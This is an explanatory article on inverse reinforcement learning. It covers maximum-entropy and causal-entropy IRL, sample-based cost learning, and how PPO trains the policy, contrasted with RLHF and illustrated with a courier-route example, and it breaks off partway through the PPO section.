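# Inverse reinforcement learning with PPO: inferring rewards from demonstrations, and how this differs from RLHF

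## Behaviour, rewards and two ways of learning a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical scores for them, and adjusts itself until the scores are high. A reward function produces the scores, and normally an engineer writes it by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is meant for tasks where nobody knows how to write one. An IRL algorithm infers a reward function that would account for the recorded behaviour of a competent person or system, then trains a program to maximise it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model into a chat assistant, also infers a reward function, but from people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. The two methods are easy to confuse because engineers have often used the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO),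 for the training step in both.

### The decision process

Both methods describe a task as a Markov decision process. Suppose a courier has to get from a depot to a customer. The state is the situation at one moment, such as the junction where the courier is standing. An action is a choice available there, such as turning left. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after the courier acts (the road may turn out to be blocked), and the reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. "Markov" refers to the assumption, as described in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that the state contains all the information needed to predict the next reward and the next state.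 The assumption fails if the courier's tiredness affects the trip but the state leaves it out.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. The discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory is its return, and the value of a state is the return that the policy earns from there on average:

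$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The entropy of a policy in a state, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, measures how spread out its choices are. Suppose the courier has three routes and takes A 70 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is about 0.80. It would be 0 if the courier always took A and about 1.10 if the courier took each route equally often.

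The courier's behaviour is hard to explain as reward maximisation. Every Markov decision process has an optimal policy with no randomness in it, so a courier who strictly maximised a reward could take the best route every day. The 70/20/10 split is optimal only if all three routes are equally good, and then the reward doesn't explain why the courier takes A so much more often than C. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists handle this by assuming that the decision maker sees something the observer does not, such as a traffic report, so that a firm choice looks random from outside. Most IRL researchers instead build the randomness into their model of behaviour and make better trajectories more probable.

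A language model fits the same scheme, with some simplifications. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which the state is the text so far, "The color of the sky", and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), here "is". The transition appends the token to the text, so the next state is certain and known in advance, which is almost never true of a robot. A discount factor of 1 makes a correct answer of 300,000 tokens worth as much as a correct answer of 300, and a lower one favours shorter answers. The reward is missing, because nothing in the text supplies a score.

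The simplification holds less well when a model uses tools. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) treat each turn of a software agent, including its reasoning and tool call, as one action. The state is the interaction history, including tool outputs, and nobody knows the transitions between states beforehand.

### Running the problem backwards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. In inverse reinforcement learning, the decision process is the same but the reward is missing, and the task is to find a reward function under which the behaviour in some recorded trajectories is optimal, or at least likely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives two reasons why the inverse problem is harder: several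 reward functions usually fit the same policy, and any inference needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward, which is complicated for humans.

The practical motive for inverse reinforcement learning is that rewards are hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of motorway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to keep changing lanes. A reward function needs an exact weight for each, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could supply the weights, even though they could both drive. Showing someone how to drive is much easier than choosing these weights. In practice, engineers guess a reward function, watch what the trained policy does, and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right.

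### Copying the demonstrator

If demonstrations are available, though, the obvious thing is to copy them and forget about rewards. Behavioural cloning does this by supervised learning. Each recorded state is an input, the demonstrator's action there is the right answer, and training looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

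where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded state-action pairs. Applied to a language model, this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the model learns to predict each token of a demonstrated response from the prompt and the tokens before it. In the version that *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) sets out for web-browsing agents, every token of a response has the same weight, whether it belongs to the action that the agent executes or to filler in its reasoning. The objective has no notion of which mistakes are expensive.

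The classic complaint about cloning is that one mistake tends to lead to more. The training data cover the states that the demonstrator visited, so an error can take the copy to a state where it has had little training and is more likely to err again. Suppose it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps and, in the worst case, never recovers. An error at step $t$ then ruins the remaining $T - t$ steps, so the expected loss is roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$ steps. With a 1 per cent error rate, that is half a step in a ten-step task and about fifty steps in a hundred-step one. In robotics the first error may be as small as a misaligned grasp, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a low imitation error on recorded data therefore does not guarantee that the robot completes the task.

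This argument is no longer decisive, though people still repeat it as if it were. The quadratic bound is a worst case, and good data with a suitable loss can avoid it. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, review a result by Foster and colleagues showing that the number of demonstrations cloning needs does not grow with the length of the task if training uses the log-probability objective above, the demonstrator's policy is among those the learner can represent, and the total reward stays within a fixed range.

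However, these conditions are demanding, and human demonstrations are seldom free of errors. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that if the errors are random and the learner must match what the demonstrator would have achieved without them, the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the length of each one. For example, if a fifth of all actions are noise, only about one in a thousand recordings of 31 actions will contain no errors.

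Li and colleagues measured the drift in language-model agents. They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix software bugs by imitating a larger teacher model. For the 4-billion-parameter student, they tracked how far its choices diverged from the teacher's in states the student had reached. Under SFT the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose again to 0.126 as training continued. It stayed near 0.10 under DAgger, an older remedy in which student and teacher take turns acting and the teacher labels every state they reach with the action it would have taken. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, the DAgger-trained models solved 27.3 and 29.8 per cent of tasks, against 22.9 and 23.4 per cent for SFT. The models are small and the rebound is modest, but it is what we would expect from the classic argument.

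DAgger needs a teacher who is available to answer questions, so a log of last year's deliveries is not enough. IRL deals with the same weakness differently, by letting the policy act, reach its own states, and receive a score there from the inferred reward. That requires a simulator or access to the real environment. For a language model writing plain text, this requirement is easy to meet because the transitions are known and trying something out means sampling more text.

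### What a reward adds to a copy

Compounding error is one reason to use IRL. An arguably stronger reason is that a reward function can be used in ways that a copied policy cannot, no matter how accurate the copy is.

An inferred reward can be read if it is simple enough. Abbeel and Ng built a driving simulator in which the car always moved faster than the traffic, and one of them drove it for two minutes in each of five styles. In one style, he kept off the road to the right but swerved back to hit cars in the right-hand lane. In another, he stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, crashing into any in his way. The two recordings show the same rate of collisions, but the inferred rewards differ. For the swerving style, collisions got the largest of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng print (0.108), while for the indifferent style they got 0.009, compared with 0.813 for being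 in the middle lane. The weights therefore distinguished wanting to crash from not caring about it. Abbeel and Ng add that the weights mostly made intuitive sense, but that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

A reward can also be optimised again after the world has changed. Rawat and Rust give the example of car taxes in Denmark, which have long been among the highest in the world. These taxes have varied so little that past behaviour gives almost no evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol left most citizens better off, increased revenue and reduced emissions. A policy copied from behaviour under the old tax could not have produced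 such a forecast, though the forecast is only as good as the inferred preferences.

A learned reward can also score behaviour that nobody has demonstrated. In the largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps inferred a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. The function captures how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

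Sometimes a reward is simpler to learn than a policy. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where rewards lay in a few of 64 regions and 30 per cent of moves did not go as intended. The reward has 64 unknown weights, whereas a policy must specify an action for each of 16,384 cells. Their IRL learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, while a learner that copied the demonstrator needed far more. The comparison somewhat favours IRL, because the copying learner moved at random in any cell it had not seen, and the IRL learner did not have to infer the grid's dynamics from the demonstrations.

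### Where the idea came from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page abstract. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they worked out the complete set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set is large, and as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out, it always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell preferred one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives.

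Abbeel and Ng then influenced much of the later work by aiming to match the demonstrator's performance without having to recover the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as "in the right lane" or "touching another car". A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. Two policies with nearly the same feature expectations therefore earn nearly the same return under any weights of bounded size, including the demonstrator's true ones. Their algorithm picks the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is negligible. The result performs about as well as the demonstrator even if the weights are wrong. Economists had been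 inferring preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, using mathematics that Rawat and Rust show to be closely related.

### The two methods in brief

The data in IRL are ungraded trajectories, such as a log of the courier's routes. The algorithm looks for a reward function that makes the recorded trajectories likely, or that scores them above the current policy's trajectories. It trains the policy on that reward, often with PPO, and usually alternates between the two steps until the policy behaves much like the demonstrator.

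RLHF learns from comparisons. A dispatcher looks at two routes, or an annotator at two answers to the same prompt, and picks the better one. Engineers fit a reward model, a network that scores whole outputs, so that the preferred output tends to get the higher score. They then train the policy to produce outputs that score higher, again often with PPO, and penalize it for moving far from the model it started as.

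## Turning demonstrations into a reward: the maximum-entropy objective

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the case where the demonstrator's whole policy is known and optimal. Call the demonstrator's action in each state $a_1$, whatever it happens to be. A reward function explains the policy if, in every state, $a_1$ leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, this test follows directly from the definition of an optimal policy. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one per state, and $P_a$ the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. The test is then

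$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

where $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the list of state values under the demonstrator's policy. Every inequality is linear in $R$, so a linear programme, a standard optimisation routine, can search for a solution.

The problem is that $R = 0$ passes, because it turns every inequality into $0 \ge 0$. Requiring the demonstrator's action to be strictly better rules out zero but helps little, because any reward that passes the stricter test still passes when divided by a million. Ng and Russell's linear programme therefore caps the reward of each state and maximises the gap between the demonstrator's action and the second-best one, summed over states. It also subtracts a penalty on the size of the rewards, which, as The Gradient explains, pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states. These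 choices are sensible, but the data do not support them over others. Martin's lecture slides list two more problems: observers usually have some trajectories rather than the full policy, and the demonstrator may not be optimal, as with the courier, who splits trips 70/20/10 between routes A, B and C.

### Matching averages

Abbeel and Ng's method matches the demonstrator's average features and does not need the demonstrator to be optimal. Suppose the courier's routes are 4, 5 and 6 kilometres long, and length is the only feature. The courier's average route length is $0.7 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 6 = 4.4$ kilometres.

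Abbeel and Ng's algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy, say "always B", which averages 5 kilometres. It then picks the weight on length, between $-1$ and 1, that makes the courier outscore that policy by the widest margin. This weight is $-1$ (shorter is better), which gives a margin of 0.6. The best policy for this reward is "always A", which averages 4 kilometres. No weight now puts the courier ahead of both policies, so the algorithm stops. To match the courier's average of 4.4 kilometres, it mixes the two policies, choosing at random before each trip with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B.

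If the arbitrary first policy had been "always C", the mixture would have been 80 per cent A and 20 per cent C. Both mixtures match the courier's average exactly, which is all that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires. They also prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But neither mixture describes the courier accurately, because each omits a route that the courier sometimes takes, and which route it omits depends on the starting policy. In the final round, the weight that maximises the margin is zero, which is the degenerate reward again.

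### The least committed distribution

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) kept the matching condition and chose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy it. Any other choice would favour some trajectories over others without a basis in the feature averages. The 60/40/0 split has an entropy of 0.67 and the 80/0/20 split has one of 0.50. The highest possible entropy at an average of 4.4 kilometres is 0.81, which comes from a split of about 68/24/8. This is close to what the courier does, though the calculation used only the average length.

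The general solution takes a few lines. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$, $f(\tau)$ its feature totals and $\tilde f$ the demonstrator's average. Maximising entropy subject to the matching condition, and to the probabilities summing to 1, means finding a stationary point of

$$-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) \;+\; \theta^\top\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) f(\tau) - \tilde f\Big) \;+\; \mu\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) - 1\Big)$$

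where $\theta$ and $\mu$ are multipliers that enforce the two conditions. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ to zero gives $\log p(\tau) = \theta^\top f(\tau) + \mu - 1$, and therefore

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp\big(R_\theta(\tau)\big)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad R_\theta(\tau) = \theta^\top f(\tau), \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(R_\theta(\tau')\big)$$

The multipliers $\theta$ that enforce the averages are also the weights of a reward function. In the courier example, the weight is $-1.06$ per kilometre, so each extra kilometre makes a route about 2.9 times less likely. The sum $Z$, called the partition function, runs over every possible trajectory and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

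This exponential form is known in physics as the Boltzmann distribution. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory 2.72 times as likely. The model therefore lets the demonstrator make mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are less likely. It does not allow for the systematic mistakes that real people also make. Because every trajectory has some probability, no recorded trip is impossible under this model, whereas a single bad turn would be inconsistent with Ng and Russell's.

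### The gradient

With a probability for every trajectory, fitting the reward becomes an ordinary maximum-likelihood problem. For $N$ demonstrations $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, the average log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_\theta(\tau_i) \;-\; \log Z(\theta)$$

The first term goes up when the demonstrations score highly. The second is a charge for high scores anywhere, and without it the learner could improve the fit for ever by raising the score of everything. Differentiating the charge gives

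$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\tau \exp\big(R_\theta(\tau)\big)\,\nabla R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla R_\theta(\tau)$$

which is the average of $\nabla R_\theta$ over the trajectories that the model itself would produce. The full gradient is therefore a difference between two averages:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla R_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla R_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

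Each update raises the reward of what the demonstrator does and lowers the reward of what the model does. Training stops when the average of $\nabla R_\theta(\tau)$ is the same over the demonstrations and the model's trajectories. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then $\nabla R_\theta(\tau)$ is $f(\tau)$, so the feature averages match and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. When each action has a certain outcome, the likelihood also has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find.

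The same formula works for a neural network. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the argument from feature matching and maximum entropy then no longer applies. Only the likelihood remains, but it still seems to work well in practice.

### Three routes, three rewards

Instead of depending on length, the reward can be a separate number for each of the courier's routes, $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$. The gradient for each route is then the courier's share of trips on it minus the model's share. When all the rewards are zero, the model gives each route probability 0.333, so the gradient for A is $0.7 - 0.333 = +0.367$. Gradient ascent then goes as follows.

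| Stage | Rewards (A, B, C) | Model's shares | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | +0.367, −0.133, −0.233 |
| After one step of size 1 | 0.367, −0.133, −0.233 | 0.464, 0.281, 0.255 | +0.236, −0.081, −0.155 |
| Optimum | 1.066, −0.187, −0.880 | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0, 0, 0 |

At the optimum, A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln(0.7/0.2) = \ln 3.5 = 1.25$ and C's by $\ln(0.7/0.1) = \ln 7 = 1.95$. The average log-likelihood has risen from $-1.10$ to $-0.80$. No reward function can raise it further, because $-0.80$ is the negative of the entropy of the courier's own choices.

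The data determine only these differences between rewards. Adding 100 to all three rewards multiplies every exponential and $Z$ by the same factor, so the shares don't change. The rewards in the table sum to zero only because the ascent started at zero. In tasks with many steps, the data leave more than a constant undetermined.

The scale of the rewards matters here, unlike in Ng and Russell's test. Doubling all three rewards would change the predicted shares to about 91, 7 and 2 per cent. In the exponential model, the size of a reward difference measures how consistently the courier picks the better route. If a route never appears in the log, the likelihood therefore keeps improving as that route's reward falls towards minus infinity, so in practice engineers add a penalty on large weights.

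### A planning problem inside every step

The learner can compute the demonstration average from the recorded data alone. To compute the model's average, it must work out how an agent with the current reward would behave, which means solving a reinforcement learning problem. Each reward update changes that behavior, so the learner has to solve the problem again.

For three routes the solution is a short sum. For a task with four actions and twenty steps there are more than a trillion action sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by working backwards from the destination. When each action has a certain outcome $s'$, and with no discounting, the recursion is

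$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. Value iteration, a textbook method for solving decision processes, uses the same recursion with $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a "soft" maximum, which is also higher when several actions are good. After the backward pass produces a policy, a forward pass follows it from the start and adds up how often it visits each state, which gives the model's average.

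Using the soft maximum instead of the ordinary one can change which preferences are inferred from demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch of road. With the ordinary maximum, the two possible first moves have equal value, so the paths get probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. With the soft maximum, the junction after the shared stretch has a value of $\ln 2$ because it offers two paths, so the shared stretch gets a probability of two thirds and each path gets a third. Under the ordinary maximum, a demonstrator who used the three paths equally would seem to prefer the two that share a road.

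Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The researchers fitted the reward on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest from their start and end points. On average, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model covered 78.8 per cent of the distance that the driver took, compared with 77.3 per cent for the ordinary-maximum model, 75.3 for a margin-based method and 72.4 for predicting the fastest route. The differences are statistically significant but not large, and the fastest route is a strong baseline. The gain in probabilities is more impressive. On a geometric average, the maximum-entropy model gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability that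 the ordinary-maximum model did. To save time, the researchers considered only reasonably good routes.

### When outcomes are uncertain

The 2008 method suits road networks because a driver who turns left reliably goes left. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues proposed multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions, on the assumption that chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how this can fail with an example in which a safe path always reaches a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth $-100$. Without discounting, the safe path has weight $e^1 = 2.72$, a successful shortcut has half that, and a failed one has almost none. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator will take the shortcut on a third of trips and succeed practically every time, as if the demonstrator could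 control the outcome.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing which entropy to maximise. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, given what the demonstrator knows at the time, and leaves out the randomness of the world. The recursion changes in one place:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

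The model now averages reward over outcomes before exponentiating, and the gradient keeps the same form. The shortcut has an expected reward of $-49.5$, compared with 1 for the safe path, so the predicted probability of taking it drops to about one in $10^{22}$.

In the same paper, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five recorded flights in which a controller tried to hover despite noise in its actions. A margin-based method learned a poor controller from these flights, because no reward function made any optimal flight match the demonstrated features. The best controller for the causal-entropy reward performed better than the recorded flights. They show that it can never perform worse than the demonstrations in this setting, where the cost is a quadratic function of position and control.

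When a language model writes plain text, each token it generates determines the next state, so the 2008 and 2010 versions are equivalent. They differ when the model calls tools whose results it cannot predict.

### The economists' route to the same formula

Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice and derive it without entropy. Rawat and Rust set out the derivation, which treats the courier's private information, such as news of roadworks, as a new random adjustment to each route's value every morning. If the adjustments are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the courier takes the route with the highest adjusted value, the probability of taking route A is exactly $\exp(r_A)/Z$. With many steps, the same assumption yields the same soft recursion as maximum causal entropy. The entropy term equals the average benefit the decision maker gets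 from the private information.

The computational bottleneck is also the same. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm, from the 1980s, searches over reward parameters in an outer loop and solves the whole decision problem in an inner loop for every candidate. In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed how to avoid most of this work by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data, using them to solve a few systems of linear equations once, and then fitting the reward. Their method suits rewards that are linear in known features and state spaces small enough to list, but it loses some precision because the estimated probabilities are noisy.

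Economists and IRL researchers interpret the randomness differently, and we can't tell from the routes alone which interpretation is right. Economists assume the courier always picks the best route, which is B on a fifth of mornings. IRL researchers usually treat the trips on B as mistakes or a taste for variety. A delivery robot built from the inferred reward should always take A if the trips on B are mistakes, but it should check the traffic first if they are responses to roadworks.

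### Replacing the exact solution with samples

None of the exact methods copes with a robot arm, whose joint angles vary continuously and whose dynamics nobody has written down. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with samples. (They speak of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) Suppose some policy produces trajectories $\tau_j$ with known probabilities $q(\tau_j)$. Weighting each sample corrects for the difference between this policy and the model:

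$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla R_\theta(\tau)\big] \approx \frac{\sum_j w_j\, \nabla R_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp\big(R_\theta(\tau_j)\big)}{q(\tau_j)}$$

The partition function no longer appears. If the current rewards imply a 70/20/10 split across routes A, B and C but the sampler takes each route equally often, weighting each sample of A by 2.1, B by 0.6 and C by 0.3 makes the estimate correct on average.

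In practice, the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the sampler. If it took A only once in a hundred trips, a batch of 50 samples would more often than not contain no A, and any A that did appear would count 70 times. Earlier sampling methods drew trajectories uniformly or from the neighbourhood of the demonstrations. The ideal sampler draws trajectories in proportion to $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))$, but that is the same policy that required too much computation for the learner to find.

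Finn and colleagues' solution was to let the sampler chase this ideal. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and record its trajectories.
2. Add them to a pool with all earlier samples.
3. Update the reward network, using the demonstrations for the first average and the weighted pool for the second.
4. Improve the policy a little on the new reward plus an entropy bonus, then return to step 1.

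Earlier methods solved the whole reinforcement learning problem each time the reward changed. Here the policy only has to stay close enough to the ideal for the weights to remain reasonable, and Gleave and Toyer note that a few steps of reinforcement learning after each reward update can be enough. Finn and colleagues also limited how far the policy could move in one iteration, partly to keep it from overfitting to a poor early reward. They did this with an optimiser that fits simple local models of the robot's dynamics. Later systems often use PPO instead.

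With small batches, Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to the sample pool because the objective often diverged without them. They also showed that dropping the importance weights, as some earlier work had suggested, gives an inconsistent estimate of the likelihood and fails to recover good cost functions.

With these precautions, the method learned neural-network rewards for two manipulation tasks on a real robot directly from human demonstrations, without hand-designed features. One task was placing a dish gently in a rack. For harder tasks, a few demonstrations may not be enough to learn a reward that is valid everywhere. In such cases, Finn and colleagues advise keeping the policy trained during the procedure, which may still do the task well.

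## How PPO optimises the policy inside inverse reinforcement learning

Finn and colleagues' loop alternates between changing the reward a little and improving the policy a little on the new reward. The policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning, and PPO is one of several algorithms that can do it. PPO is a policy-gradient method, so it learns from sampled trajectories and a score for each step.

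### From samples to a gradient

Let $\phi$ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, since $\theta$ already stands for the reward's. The quantity to raise is the average total reward, $J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\phi}[R_\theta(\tau)]$. Changing $\phi$ doesn't change the reward of any given trajectory, only how often that trajectory occurs. The gradient therefore has to come through the probabilities, and the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns it into an average that samples can estimate:

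$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_\tau R_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi p_\phi(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\phi}\big[R_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\tau)\big]$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. As Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of a course on RLHF, spells out, the transition terms do not depend on $\phi$ and drop out of the gradient:

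$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\phi}\Big[R_\theta(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

To use this formula, the learner runs the policy, adds up the reward of each trajectory, and makes every action in that trajectory more likely in proportion to the total.

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. We can reduce the noise by counting only the rewards that come after an action, since the action cannot have affected earlier ones. Subtracting a baseline, which can be any number that depends on the state but not on the action, can also reduce it. The baseline doesn't change the average gradient, because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so its contributions average to zero across actions.

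The baseline matters especially in IRL because the data don't determine what constant is added to every reward. After the first reward update in the three-route example, the rewards for A, B and C were 0.367, −0.133 and −0.233. If 100 were added to each and there were no baseline, every sampled trip would raise the probability of its own route with a weight of about 100. The small differences between the routes' rewards would show up only after averaging over a very large number of trips.

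A natural baseline is the value of the state, and subtracting it gives the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. At this point in the example, the policy still takes each route a third of the time, so the average reward is zero (or 100 with the constant added), and the advantages are 0.367, −0.133 and −0.233 either way. The gradient makes route A more likely and the other two less likely.

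### Estimating the advantage

Nobody knows the true values, so PPO usually trains a second network, the value network, to predict the return from each state. The simplest way to use it is to ask whether one step turned out better than the network predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts a return of 2 from the depot and 3 from the next junction. The courier earns −0.5 on the first stretch and 1 on the second, and the trip ends. Without discounting, $\delta_0 = -0.5 + 3 - 2 = 0.5$, so the first turn looks good. But the whole trip earned only 0.5, which gives the same turn an advantage of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The first estimate is wrong if the network overestimates the return from the junction, and the second is misleading if the courier had bad luck on the second stretch.

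Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blend the two with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step estimate and $\lambda = 1$ gives the whole-trip estimate. At $\lambda = 0.95$, which Lambert gives as the usual default for language models, the courier's first turn scores $0.5 + 0.95 \times (-2) = -1.4$. Schulman and colleagues consider bias a worse problem than noise, because more samples reduce noise but don't remove the bias from an inaccurate value network.

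Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, leaves every true advantage unchanged, so the same actions remain better than average. An inferred reward can easily contain such a term, which may make the value network's task easier or harder. A more practical difficulty in IRL is that the reward changes every round, so the values the network is learning to predict keep changing too.

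### How far to step

The gradient gives the direction of a policy update but not its size. If the step is too large, the policy can reach states where the old advantage estimates no longer apply, and the next batch of data then comes from a bad policy. Small steps are safer but waste data, since each batch supports only one step.

To take a longer step, the learner needs to predict how a new policy would do using trajectories from the old one. As in Finn and colleagues' sampler, it reweights the samples by a ratio of probabilities:

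$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t(\phi)\,\hat A_t\big], \qquad \rho_t(\phi) = \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This surrogate objective corrects for the new policy's different actions but not for the different states that they lead to, so it is reliable only while the two policies are similar. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how similar. They measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. Moving the courier's policy from equal thirds to 40/30/30 is a divergence of about 0.0095, and moving it to 70/20/10 is about 0.32. They proved that the true return rises by at least what the surrogate predicts, minus $C$ times the largest divergence in any state, where

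$$C = \frac{4\gamma\,\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The guarantee's penalty is too large to use directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages no larger than 1, $C$ is 39,600, so the move to 40/30/30 would incur a penalty of about 375, while the most any policy could gain under these assumptions is 100. Their algorithm, TRPO, therefore drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate subject to a fixed cap on the average divergence. The cap has no such proof, but TRPO still tended to improve steadily in their experiments. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the bound as a starting point, restating it for training language models.

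TRPO has to approximate the curvature of the divergence at every update, which makes it fairly complicated, and it does not work with some common network designs, such as one network shared between policy and value. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the cap with a change to the objective that takes a few lines of code:

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

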